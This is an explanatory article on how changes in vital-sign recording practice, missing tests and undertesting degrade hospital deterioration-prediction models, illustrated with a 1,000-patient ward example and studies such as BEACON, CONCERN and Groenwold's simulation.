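A model that can predict deterioration before staff suspect it may still fail when staff start to record vital signs differently. An observation-process shift is a change in how or when staff record measurements between the data a model was trained on and the place where it is used. A model that uses recording frequency learned how the number of checks related to deterioration under the old practice, and that relationship may no longer hold, even if patients are just as ill as before.

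### What changes recording practice

The most obvious cause of a change in recording practice is a move to another hospital with a different protocol. A protocol can also change within one hospital, as Portsmouth's did in 2019. Practice also differs in ways that protocols don't specify. *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, 2021) cites research showing that doctors' experience, their tolerance of uncertainty and their hospital's resources affect how many tests they order.

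A hospital might also cut night-time checks to let patients sleep. At 06:00, the time since a patient's last set of vital signs might then be eight hours instead of four. If long gaps were associated with low risk in the training data, a model that uses this time would predict a lower risk for these patients every morning. A staff shortage can have the same effect at any hour.

New devices can change the record more abruptly. In *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System*, hospital staff scored patients four times a day, whereas the ward's monitoring system supplied vital signs automatically. If such a system entered a heart rate every hour, the expected daily maximum for the stable patient in the earlier example would rise from 90 beats per minute with four readings to 99 with 24. A model trained on the old maxima would then overestimate the risk for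 the whole ward. The study's simulated score used the median of an hour's readings, which does not tend to rise as readings are added. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026), a machine-learning study, uses the same kind of change as a realistic test. It trains models on data with selective gaps and tests them on data with random gaps or none, as automated collection might produce.

The model itself can also change recording practice, because its alerts prompt extra checks.

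### The ward of 1,000 patients at two other hospitals

Suppose two other hospitals adopt the model whose only input is the flag for close watching. Each has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 will deteriorate, as before. Staff at the first are more cautious and closely watch 40% of stable patients instead of 10%. The second is short of staff, so fewer patients are closely watched, both among those who will deteriorate and among those who are stable.

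| | Original hospital | Cautious hospital | Short-staffed hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients watched closely | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Stable patients watched closely | 95 of 950 | 380 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 30% | 9.5% | 34% |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Deteriorations the model predicts | 50 | 131 | 28 |

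At the cautious hospital, the model ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and ties with probability 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. The model still gives every flagged patient a risk of 30%, so it predicts 131 deteriorations when only 50 will happen, and staff would soon notice the false alarms.

The error at the short-staffed hospital is harder to notice because about a third of the flagged patients deteriorate, as the model predicts. But 30 of the unflagged patients also deteriorate, which is a rate of 3.2%, while the model predicts 1.2%.

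### The "curse of knowing"

As the earlier lactate example showed, a model that bases its predictions partly on which values are missing can fail once doctors learn which measurements are predictive and order them for more patients. Groenwold calls this the "curse of knowing".

A simulation illustrates the damage. Groenwold generated 20,000 synthetic people with two characteristics, each a random number between 0 and 1. Doctors can measure one of them, X, but never the other, U. Both affect the outcome and the chance that X is missing:

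- risk of the outcome = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(5 − 3X − 5U))
- chance that X is missing = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−3 + 2X + 2U + 4XU))

Someone with 0.2 for both characteristics has a 3% risk of the outcome and an 88% chance of having no recorded X, compared with 80% and 6% for someone with 0.8 for both. Overall, about 34% of people have the outcome and about half have no recorded X.

Groenwold trained models on these people and tested them on another 20,000 in four scenarios. In the first, X was missing for the same reasons as in training. In the second, doctors measured X in everyone. In the third, X was missing for a random half of people, and in the fourth, it was missing for everyone. One type of model used a missingness indicator, and another used multiple imputation, which fills each gap with plausible values. The C-statistic is the same as the AUROC here.

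| X in the new data | C-statistic with indicator | C-statistic with multiple imputation | Average error with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing as in training | 0.699 | 0.622 | Almost none |
| Never missing | 0.663 | 0.663 | 10 points too high |
| Missing at random | 0.541 | 0.663 | 2 to 4 points too low |
| Always missing | 0.500 | Not possible | 15 points too low |

A model trained and tested with no missing values had a C-statistic of 0.663. Adding a missingness indicator raised this to 0.699 because whether X is missing is related to U, which nobody can measure directly. When doctors measured X in everyone, the C-statistic of the model with the indicator fell back to 0.663. It then ranked people no worse than a model that had never used missingness, but its predicted risks were 10 percentage points too high on average. Its estimate of X's effect came from people whose doctors had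 chosen to measure X, and those people tended to have a high U.

Leaving out the indicator would not have fixed this error. Groenwold also trained a model without the indicator, using only people with a recorded X, and its predictions were too high by exactly the same amount. This supports the earlier point that a measurement taken because of worry still reflects that worry after a developer has removed every count of measurements.

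The third scenario worsened the ranking more. The model had learned that people with a missing X had a risk of about 20%, and it still assigned them that risk when the gaps had become random. The result for multiple imputation, which seems unaffected, is too favourable because Groenwold's imputation used the outcome to fill in X, and nobody knows the outcome when a patient needs a prediction.

Whether a prediction tool changes how staff record vital signs depends partly on what they can see of how it works. Groenwold expects recording habits to change more with a paper score chart, which lists its inputs, than with software that only flags high-risk patients. CONCERN is between the two, because nurses can double-click its icon to see which of their entries raised the score.

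### When a predictor stays valid

*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* gives a formal condition for when a change in missing values does no harm. Write X_obs for the recorded values, X_mis for the missing ones, and M for the pattern of gaps. The best possible prediction uses both X_obs and M. In effect, it averages over the values that X_mis might have, which have the distribution

p(X_mis | X_obs, M) = p(X_mis | X_obs) × p(M | X_obs, X_mis) ÷ p(M | X_obs)

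If the gaps depend only on recorded values, the last two terms are equal and cancel. M then disappears from the right-hand side, so a new pattern of gaps doesn't change the best prediction. Statisticians call such missingness ignorable. The theorem requires missingness to be ignorable both in the training data and in the hospital that uses the model, and it assumes that nothing else about the patients changes.

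Suppose a protocol calls for a lactate test whenever NEWS2 reaches 7, and the hospital lowers the threshold to 5. If doctors follow the protocol exactly and the model receives the score, the best prediction for each patient stays the same. If doctors instead order the test for patients with grey skin, which nobody records, an absent test suggests a normal lactate. A new policy of testing everyone, or a random half, would remove this link between testing and lactate, and the old model's predictions would no longer be the best ones.

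The theorem guarantees that a predictor stays valid when the gaps in recording add no information beyond the recorded values. Nurses' worry is useful to a model because it adds such information, so the guarantee does not cover models that use it.

The guarantee also fails if the gaps at the new hospital depend on the outcome in a new way. Nurses can create much the same pattern in the data when they respond to unrecorded signs of the coming outcome. If the new hospital has no gaps, however, developers can use the outcome to fill gaps in the training data and still learn the right predictor for complete records, provided that only recorded values and the outcome affected the training gaps.

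Leaving out the pattern of gaps is not a free solution either. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two probabilities that a developer might want to predict:

- P(Y | X_obs), which ignores the pattern of gaps
- P(Y | X_obs, M), which uses it

In their example, a patient with a severe brain injury may be unable to tell the hospital about a blood-thinning drug, so such an injury is more likely when the answer is missing. They show that developers can learn the second probability from enough data, whatever causes the gaps, but that the first may be impossible to learn when the gaps depend on unrecorded values.

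On the ward of 1,000 patients, a model that ignores the flag predicts a 5% risk for everyone. That is correct on average at all three hospitals, but the AUROC is 0.5 at each. With the flag, the AUROC at the cautious hospital is 0.70, although the predicted risks are badly wrong. A hospital that wants to rank patients might still prefer the flag, while one that acts on a fixed risk threshold would have good reason to avoid it.

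### Networks designed for changing gaps

*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* also introduces NeuMISE, a neural network that fills gaps and predicts the outcome together. It starts from the recorded values and repeatedly applies a learned table of weights, W:

x_new = m × (W x_old) + (1 − m) × x_recorded

Here m is 1 for a missing value and 0 for a recorded one, so only the gaps change. If lactate and albumin are missing, the first round estimates both from the pulse and other recorded values. The next round uses each estimate to refine the other. A final layer turns the completed record into a prediction, and training adjusts all the weights together to reduce prediction errors.

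NeuMISE is a small change to an earlier network, NeuMiss. NeuMiss alters the recorded entries instead of the gaps, so it transforms every value in a complete record, although it may have seen hardly any complete records in training. NeuMISE alters the gaps, so it passes a complete record to the final layer unchanged.

The researchers trained several methods on 100,000 synthetic records with 50 variables and half the values missing. They then tested the methods on records with a quarter of the values missing, or none. NeuMISE stayed closest to the best possible predictor. It performed less well when the share of missing values rose from 25% to 50%. A staff shortage would also increase the share of missing values.

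When missing values depended on the outcome, NeuMiss and a method that used missingness indicators beat even the ideal predictor for complete data, as long as the pattern of missing values stayed the same. When the pattern changed, they often did worse than predicting the average for everyone. NeuMISE was more robust, but its predictions were still bad. Multiple imputation was the least accurate method when the pattern stayed the same, but it kept its accuracy when the pattern changed. None of these tests used vital signs, and the only one with real records, from American births, used a simulated outcome.

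*Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Hong, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents MissCVAE, a model that keeps the pattern of gaps as an input but limits how much it can rely on that pattern. It uses the kind of autoencoder that Gillies and colleagues used to create synthetic patients. One encoder compresses the pattern into a short list of numbers, and a second does the same for the recorded values, given that pattern. A survival network then predicts risk over time from both lists. Similar patterns should receive similar numbers, so the model can treat a pattern that was not in its training data like the most similar ones that were.

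In their simulation, a hidden state of health affected both the outcome and which of 15 measurements were missing. Hong and colleagues knew each synthetic patient's true risk, so they could measure the error of the predictions directly (lower is better):

| Method | Same pattern of gaps | Changed pattern | Patterns absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MissCVAE | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.196 |
| Missingness indicators | 0.158 | 0.171 | 0.224 |
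| Regression imputation | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.231 |

MissCVAE lost less accuracy than the indicators after the change. In that test it beat regression imputation by only 0.003, less than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 0.005. Its advantage was clearer for patterns absent from training.

The gains on real records were mixed. Hong and colleagues trained models on family doctors' records from London and tested them in North East England. For chronic kidney disease, MissCVAE and the indicators ranked patients about equally well (C-indexes of 0.761 and 0.762), but MissCVAE did better on a measure that also reflects the predicted probabilities. For death from any cause, the indicators ranked patients slightly better (0.706 against 0.700). The inputs included laboratory results from periods of a year or more, so the study provides little evidence about checks made hours apart.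 The two regions also differ in ways other than recording practice.

### Tests at other hospitals and in patient subgroups

Singh and colleagues compared recurrent networks with and without missingness indicators on 48,336 intensive-care records. They tested predictions of death and length of stay on patients from the same hospital system as the training data, and predictions of sepsis on patients from a different system.

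| Task | Test hospital | AUROC with indicators | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Same system | 0.842 | 0.830 |
| Stay longer than three days | Same system | 0.814 | 0.737 |
| Sepsis at any time, judged from the whole record | Different system | 0.907 | 0.889 |
| Sepsis, predicted every hour | Different system | 0.757 | 0.766 |

The third row is weak evidence that the indicators still work at a new hospital, because that model received the whole record, including tests that doctors ordered after they had recognised sepsis. Doctors in both systems no doubt order similar tests once they suspect it. In the hourly task, which is closer to how a hospital would use a warning system, the indicators led to earlier detection but more false alarms and a slightly lower AUROC overall. Singh and colleagues do not give sepsis results for new patients at the training hospital, so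 it is unclear whether the change of hospital caused the lower AUROC.

The benefit also varied between groups of patients. For death in hospital, indicators raised the AUROC by 0.026 in patients aged 35 to 45 and by 0.008 to 0.015 in age groups over 55. They lowered it slightly in patients under 35 and those aged 45 to 55, and made no real difference in coronary care. For length of stay, the gain was 0.155 in the youngest group and only 0.007 in those aged 55 to 65. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since the youngest group had 268 patients and the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC for death ran from 0.74 to 0.93. Still, a hospital with an unusual mix of patients may not get the average benefit.

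The sepsis records came from a 2019 competition in which teams could not see data from a third hospital system. Singh and colleagues report that scores dropped substantially on that system's data, and that models with more elaborate inputs describing missing measurements dropped further than those with simple indicators or none. This is better evidence that such inputs transfer poorly to new hospitals, although the teams' models also differed in other ways.

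Models that don't count measurements can also perform well at hospitals where they weren't trained. In *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested VitalCare, a commercial model trained at a large hospital in Seoul, at another Korean hospital without retraining it. Its AUROC for death, resuscitation or unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours was 0.865. VitalCare mainly uses five vital signs and age, and it assumes a normal result for any blood test that a patient has never had. The study did not test a version that used recording frequency, so it cannot show which approach transfers better.

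### When alerts lead to extra checks

An alert can change the data behind the next prediction. In the earlier model, stable patients average 6 sets of vital signs a day and patients in trouble average 12. A stable patient who happens to have had 11 sets in the past 24 hours gets a 21% probability of being in trouble. If the hospital's threshold is 20%, the model raises an alert, and a nurse takes three more sets. All the readings are normal, but the count is now 14 and the probability rises to 68%. If the hospital also requires hourly checks after any alert, the patient will have 24 sets by the next day and a probability above 99.9%, so the extra checks will keep the alert active.

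A model that also uses the vital-sign values could partly offset this error, because normal readings should lower the predicted risk. Extra checks can also reveal a real problem, so a score that rises after an alert is not necessarily wrong.

Reasonable evidence supports the first half of the loop, in which warnings lead staff to measure more. *The effect of early warning scoring systems on adverse outcome* reviewed eight studies of surgical patients. Five reported how often staff recorded vital signs, and all five found more frequent recording after a score was introduced. Most of the studies compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed. A score such as NEWS2 also comes with a timetable for more frequent checks, whereas an alert from a model may not.

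The way a hospital displays a score seems to matter less. Wong, Bonnici and colleagues studied Oxford wards as they moved from paper charts to tablets that calculated the score and displayed the protocol's advice (*Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol*, 2024). After a patient's first high score, the median time to the next set of vital signs was 128 minutes on paper and 131 minutes with the tablet, though the protocol required a check within an hour. The score and protocol were the same in both groups, so we can't learn from this study what happens when a hospital adds a new kind of alert.

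The most recent evidence is about tests and treatment. Kim and colleagues found that staff ordered more laboratory tests and changed oxygen treatment more often in the two hours after VitalCare's first alarm than after equivalent alarms during a period when alarms were hidden from them. This was another before-and-after comparison, and some of the researchers work for AITRICS, the company behind the model. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that testing rose from 60% to 74% in the four hours after an alarm from a model called BEACON.

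No published study appears to have followed the whole feedback loop for vital signs, in which an alert leads to extra checks and the extra checks lead to a higher score. Records from the CONCERN trial could help, since only half of the units displayed the score. Researchers could calculate the scores that patients on the usual-care units would have had, then compare how often nurses in each group recorded vital signs after a patient's first yellow or red score. It would be strong evidence of a loop if nurses recorded vital signs more often on the units with the display and higher scores followed in patients who stayed well.

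### Monitoring and retraining

Developers could reply that hospitals can watch for a shift and retrain the model when one occurs. CONCERN's developers planned to do this every three months, but an interim check at the first of the trial's two health systems showed no need for an update. This is mildly reassuring, but one check provides little evidence about longer periods or other hospitals.

A large shift should be fairly easy to detect. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes cumulative-sum charts, which add up departures from expected performance until the total crosses a threshold and prompts a review. The paper proposes them for AI systems that check other clinical AI, but they would suit a ward model too. At the cautious hospital, the model predicts about 13 deteriorations per 100 patients and 5 occur, so the total would grow by about 8 per 100 patients.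 Charting recording frequency would reveal the shift even sooner, because the hospital would not have to wait for outcomes. There, 42% of patients are closely watched, compared with 13.5% in the training data.

Retraining only partly corrects the model. If the cautious hospital retrains it on local records, the predicted risk for flagged patients falls from 30% to the correct 9.5%. But the AUROC stays at 0.70, because the flag is now worse at separating patients who deteriorate from those who do not, and retraining cannot restore the lost information. Raising the AUROC would require better inputs.

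Retraining can also expose a model to outcomes that its own alerts have changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose high predicted risk of readmission leads to follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Suppose alerts at the original hospital help staff save 20 of the 40 flagged patients who would have deteriorated. The new records then show deterioration in 20 of 135 flagged patients, or 15%, and a model retrained on them halves its risk estimate for patients who would be in just as much danger without the extra care. If the new estimate falls below the alert threshold, staff may stop providing that care.

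Updating a model can cause other problems. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates to models at two American academic centres and found that the new versions missed some alerts. These updates added new kinds of data, mainly laboratory results, and the study did not measure harm to patients. The missed alerts are still a good reason to compare the old and new versions patient by patient before replacing the old one.

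No field study appears to have tested whether monitoring and retraining keep a ward model accurate after recording practice changes. Until one does, a hospital whose model uses recording frequency would be wise to keep NEWS2 running alongside it, since the NEWS2 score does not depend on how many times staff have checked the patient.

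## What happens to deteriorating patients whom nobody suspects?

Patients who are getting worse unnoticed have the most to gain from a warning system. On the ward of 1,000, they are the ten deteriorating patients among the 865 whom staff are not watching closely. A model that uses recording frequency will tend to give them lower scores than closely watched patients with the same vital signs, because patients with few checks in the training data were usually well.

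Suppose a patient has readings that are five times as common in patients who will deteriorate as in those who won't, whether or not staff are watching closely. The readings multiply the odds of deterioration by five:

| What the model uses | Risk without the readings | Risk with the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Readings only | 5% | 21% |
| Readings, and the patient is closely watched | 30% | 68% |
| Readings, and the patient is not closely watched | 1.2% | 5.5% |

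If the hospital sends an alert at a predicted risk of 20%, the patient whom nobody is watching triggers one only if the model doesn't use the flag. The 5.5% is correct on average, so a calibration test would not detect a problem. But a model that uses the flag sends its alerts about patients whom staff are already watching, and not about the others.

### The awareness deadlock

Prasad and colleagues describe how this could do harm. A doctor doesn't suspect sepsis, so doesn't order a lactate test. Most untested patients in the model's training data were well, so the model predicts a low risk. The low score reassures the doctor, who puts off the test for longer. They call this an "awareness deadlock", and point out that such a model would be worse than none because it reinforces the doctor's mistake.

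Prasad and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model for emergency departments with a reported AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97. Its developers replaced every missing value with −9,999, which Prasad and colleagues describe as an impossibly reassuring lactate result. A decision tree could also use −9,999, like other filled-in values, as a label for untested patients, with much the same effect. In the training data that Prasad and colleagues collected for their own models, 51% of patients without sepsis had no lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. Only about 2% of the untested patients had sepsis, against 49% of the whole group, so a model could nearly rule out sepsis because the test was missing.

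The deadlock occurs only if the model lowers its estimate when data are absent or old and staff act on that low estimate. Prasad and colleagues present it as a theoretical risk, and no study appears to have measured whether low scores delay tests. The risk probably depends largely on how the system displays its scores. A system that only sends alerts never shows staff a low score, although they may come to find the absence of alerts reassuring. CONCERN shows a green icon for low risk, so a patient whose nurse has noticed nothing will usually have one. Fewer patients died on the units that displayed CONCERN, but the trial did not report separate results for patients whom nobody suspected of deteriorating.

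### BEACON in Bern

There is now direct evidence that a model's estimates can fall as its data age. BEACON predicts circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive-care unit at the University Hospital of Bern, Switzerland. It uses boosted decision trees and updates each patient's risk every five minutes. During a randomised trial of its alerts, researchers recorded its predictions with MedLog, a standard format for logging a medical AI system's inputs and outputs and what happens afterwards. *A global log for medical AI* analyses 223,840 of these records, covering 212 patients over about three months.

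The researchers examined predictions from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when a good model would predict high risk. The average predicted risk was 0.18 if the latest lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01, about 95% lower, if it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for recovery when the data were only out of date.

The age of the lactate result may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison involves different patients at different moments. Staff who had not tested a patient's lactate for 22 hours probably had reason to think the patient was stable, and the other readings may have looked better too. A cleaner test would be to rerun the model on a single record with only the age of the lactate result changed. The log keeps references to the model's inputs, so the researchers should be able to do this.

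Before the model went into use, BEACON's developers looked for the problem by resampling the test data to imitate measurements at even intervals. They found only a minor effect. But they had classed moments with no blood pressure or lactate measurement, when laboratory results were out of date, as "ambiguous" and left them out of both training and testing.

Patients tended to have newer data after an alarm. The lactate testing rates mentioned earlier compare matched periods without an alarm (60%) with the four hours after an alarm for circulatory failure (74%) in the same patients. After adjustment for the age of the previous result, a test was 1.84 times as likely at any given moment after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). The alarm may not have caused the test, since the same deterioration could have set off the alarm and worried the staff. If it did, high scores lead to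 new tests. Patients with low scores would then be left with aging data, which would lower their scores further, but the study has no evidence on this effect.

BEACON also gave about one in six of its alarms in the first hour after admission, when they were least needed because doctors were already at the bedside. The hospital now withholds those alarms.

### From lactate tests to ward vital signs

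Doctors order a lactate test when they see a reason to, whereas staff take vital signs on a timetable, so gaps of 22 hours should be rare on most wards. A ward model could still go wrong in the same way if its inputs include the time since the last check. Under NEWS2, patients who last scored 0 have the longest intervals between checks, so the model would learn to associate long gaps with low risk. If a patient scores 0 at 20:00, starts to deteriorate at midnight and has not been checked again by 06:00, the model still has only the 20:00 readings, and its risk estimate may have fallen all night. The NEWS2 score would be just as out of date, but it would have stayed the same overnight.

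Prediction is harder on the ward in one respect. BEACON could use continuous monitor readings when the lactate result was old, but a ward model often has nothing newer than the last set of vital signs. However, nearly every patient gets a new set on the morning round, which limits how long the error can last.

The error could also run in the opposite direction in a model trained to predict death, because staff stop routine checks at the end of life. Developers can find out which way a model errs by plotting predicted risk against the age of the last readings for patients who later deteriorated, as the Bern researchers did.

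### Missing tests before anyone suspects sepsis

When doctors begin to suspect sepsis, they often lack the blood test results that would show organ failure. In *The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness*, Lam, Boussina and colleagues studied 5,985 patients at two San Diego hospitals who met the definition of sepsis used by the American government's health insurance programmes. They treated the first blood culture or antibiotic as the time staff began to suspect sepsis, and compared it with the time the record first showed organ failure. They also counted how many of five relevant blood tests had no result in the six hours before suspicion.

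| Unit | Patients | Organ failure recorded after suspicion | Tests missing if recorded before | Tests missing if recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 4,144 | 49% | 2.8 of 5 | 4.2 of 5 |
| Wards | 678 | 31% | 3.4 of 5 | 4.0 of 5 |
| Intensive care | 1,163 | 14% | 3.2 of 5 | 4.0 of 5 |

On the wards, when organ failure was recorded after suspicion, the median delay was 6.8 hours. Lam and colleagues suggest that earlier tests might have revealed it sooner. That is plausible, but their method would produce part of the pattern in the table anyway. Organ failure is recorded only when a measurement shows it, so patients with fewer results will tend to have a later recorded time. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether a patient's organs had failed before the test.

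The study found no missing vital signs, but it checked only whether a measurement existed, not whether staff took measurements often enough to catch a change. All 5,985 patients had a culture or antibiotics, which means staff eventually suspected sepsis in each of them. The study therefore covers late suspicion and excludes patients whom nobody ever suspected.

### Missed cases that count as healthy patients

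These patients can also go uncounted when a model is evaluated. If the outcome is defined by a test result, an untested patient cannot be recorded as having it. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) explains that many developers label untested patients as not having the condition. They do this because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else. But every missed case is then counted as a healthy patient.

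Suppose that deterioration on the ward of 1,000 patients counts only if a blood test confirms it. Staff test all 40 closely watched patients who deteriorate, but only 2 of the 10 others who deteriorate.

| | What happened | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorated | 50 | 42 |
| Share of them with the flag on | 80% | 95% |
| Rate among patients not closely watched | 1.2% | 0.2% |
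| AUROC of the flag | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The flag seems to improve because staff missed eight patients. If a better model identified all eight, they would count as false alarms. A model retrained on these records would also estimate the risk for patients outside the closely watched group at 0.2%, a fifth of the true figure.

BEACON's outcome, circulatory failure, has this weakness because it requires a lactate level above 2 mmol/l, together with low blood pressure or a drug to support the circulation. A patient with falling blood pressure and no lactate test doesn't meet the definition. The average risk of 0.01 presumably comes only from patients whom staff eventually tested, and nobody knows what the model predicted for patients whose failure went unrecorded.

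Removing staff actions from the model's inputs does not help because those actions still affect the outcome, as Yang and colleagues point out. Death and cardiac arrest are recorded without a test, but using them as the outcome still leaves out patients who deteriorate unnoticed and recover, perhaps after a longer illness than necessary. To count those patients, a hospital would have to measure some people whom staff had no reason to measure, for example through random checks.

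Missed cases can also affect later care. Chang and colleagues describe a loop in which doctors test one group of patients less often, the model underestimates that group's risk, and the low predictions discourage testing further. They worked out when this would make a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another:

- If the groups have the same mix of inputs and the same relationship between inputs and disease, no gap appears even if doctors test one group less, because the model cannot tell the groups apart.
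- If one group is at higher risk overall, no gap appears so long as the lower-risk group is the one that doctors undertest. This result needs some simplifying assumptions, including that doctors test patients above a threshold of risk.
- Gaps can appear if doctors undertest the higher-risk group, or if the disease looks different in the two groups, as heart attacks can in women and men.

The absence of a gap is weak reassurance, however, since a model can miss untested patients equally often in both groups.

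### Which patients staff measure less often

Differences of this kind exist in intensive care, though most are small. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, analysed the first 24 hours of intensive care for 23,426 adults at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. These are the average numbers of measurements, adjusted for severity of illness and for other characteristics such as age, sex and insurance:

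| | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 34.22 | 32.79 | 4% fewer |
| Oxygen saturation | 30.64 | 28.83 | 6% fewer |
| Temperature | 11.70 | 9.65 | 18% fewer |

Hispanic patients had 32.39 blood-pressure measurements. Age mattered about as much as race. Patients aged 65 or over had 12.2 temperature measurements, and those aged 18 to 30 had 9.7. Women had about one fewer than men.

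Severity of illness, as measured by the two scores in the analysis, does not explain these differences. But severity scores depend on measurements too. If staff measure a patient less often, they catch fewer extreme values and the patient looks less ill, so adjusting for the score could hide part of a real difference. Factors left out of the adjustments, such as the reason for admission, could also exaggerate the difference. The study's title attributes the pattern to implicit bias, which is one of several possible causes.

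A larger study of blood tests shows how much such explanations can matter. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White patients in the emergency departments of two American hospitals. In Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a full blood count, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. The gap shrank to 1.7 points among patients matched on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, so these factors accounted for about four-fifths of it. White patients were also slightly more likely to have a blood culture (10.3% against 9.5%), which many definitions of sepsis require. Black patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage.

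For lactate, there was little sign of undertesting by race. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied 15,601 patients with sepsis in intensive care at the same Boston hospital. Black patients had slightly higher odds of a test on the first day (odds ratio 1.19, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34), and women had 6% fewer tests over their stay. The difference by type of admission was much larger, as patients with planned admissions had a testing rate 70% higher than other patients. But all of these patients met a definition of sepsis that depends on staff having suspected an infection, so the study cannot detect differences in which patients staff suspect of having one.

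Whether gaps of a few percent affect predictions depends on how heavily a model relies on counts. Shi and colleagues found that measurement patterns alone predicted death in intensive care within 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.76. The recorded values alone reached 0.85, and the two together reached 0.86. A model with good values therefore gains little from the counts. A model that relies heavily on counts could be sensitive to small differences. In the earlier example with averages of 6 and 12 sets a day, a patient with 14 sets had a 68% probability of being in trouble, and one with 13 sets would have 52%.

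BEACON was less accurate for women than for men (AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.87 for circulatory failure). Only 64 of its 212 patients were women, and the researchers did not establish whether differences in testing caused the gap.

Filling in missing values does not reliably make a model fairer. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) compares two simple methods, one using the average for all patients and the other the average for the patient's own group. The group average can be worse, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose doctors test lactate only in patients they expect to have a high result. The recorded results average 3 mmol/l across the hospital and 4 in a small minority group, but the untested patients in that group would have averaged 1. Using the group average would overestimate their lactate by 3 mmol/l on average, compared with 2 for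 the hospital average.

If doctors had tested the group at random, its own average would have been the better choice. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that the recorded data cannot show which method is better, because that depends on the values nobody measured. In simulations and real intensive-care records, they found that no method consistently reduced the gaps between groups, and that methods with similar overall accuracy could favour different groups. They recommend that developers try several methods and report the results for each group.

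### Showing the age of the data and prompting a new check

Defenders of using recording frequency as a predictor can reply that much of the harm comes from how hospitals present the score. A screen could show "last checked nine hours ago" beside the estimate, or withhold the estimate once the readings are too old. Staff would then be less likely to mistake a lack of data for good news. This seems sensible and inexpensive, but no published study appears to have tested whether it prevents false reassurance.

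Prompting staff to measure the patient again would help more, because the new measurements would supply the missing data. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a model using only information available for nearly every patient on arrival could prompt staff to "consider recheck of vital signs within the next hour" or to order a lactate test. At a threshold meant for screening, their model with three extra questions detected an average of 79% of sepsis cases at four hospitals, and 52% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

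The second figure would be much lower in practice, because the researchers had added patients who were likely to have sepsis. About 4% of the patients they selected at random had it. At that rate, and with the same accuracy, about 9% of flagged patients would have sepsis. The model also depends partly on suspicion, because one of its questions is whether anyone had recorded a concern about bacterial infection before the patient arrived. Reviewers answered the questions from patients' notes, but Prasad and colleagues expect that busy staff might ignore the questions.

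Evidence that staff respond to prompts is mixed. The extra lactate tests after BEACON's alarms suggest that they do, but on the Oxford wards, patients with high scores were not checked again any sooner when tablets displayed the protocol's advice. One alternative is to automate the decision. Lam and colleagues plan a system that would itself order blood tests for high-risk patients before anyone suspects sepsis. They have not yet reported results, and five of the six researchers founded or work for a company that develops such tools. On a ward without monitors, software could not take a set of vital signs, so a nurse would still have to respond to the prompt.

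A recheck takes much less staff time than an emergency call, so it can have a much lower threshold. The patient in the first example had a risk of 5.5%, well short of the 20% needed for an alert. If the hospital asked for a new set of vital signs at 5%, staff would check about 18 such patients for each one who was going to deteriorate. At five minutes a set, this would take an hour and a half. The hospital would need to mark these sets as prompted, so that a model does not count them as signs of a nurse's worry.
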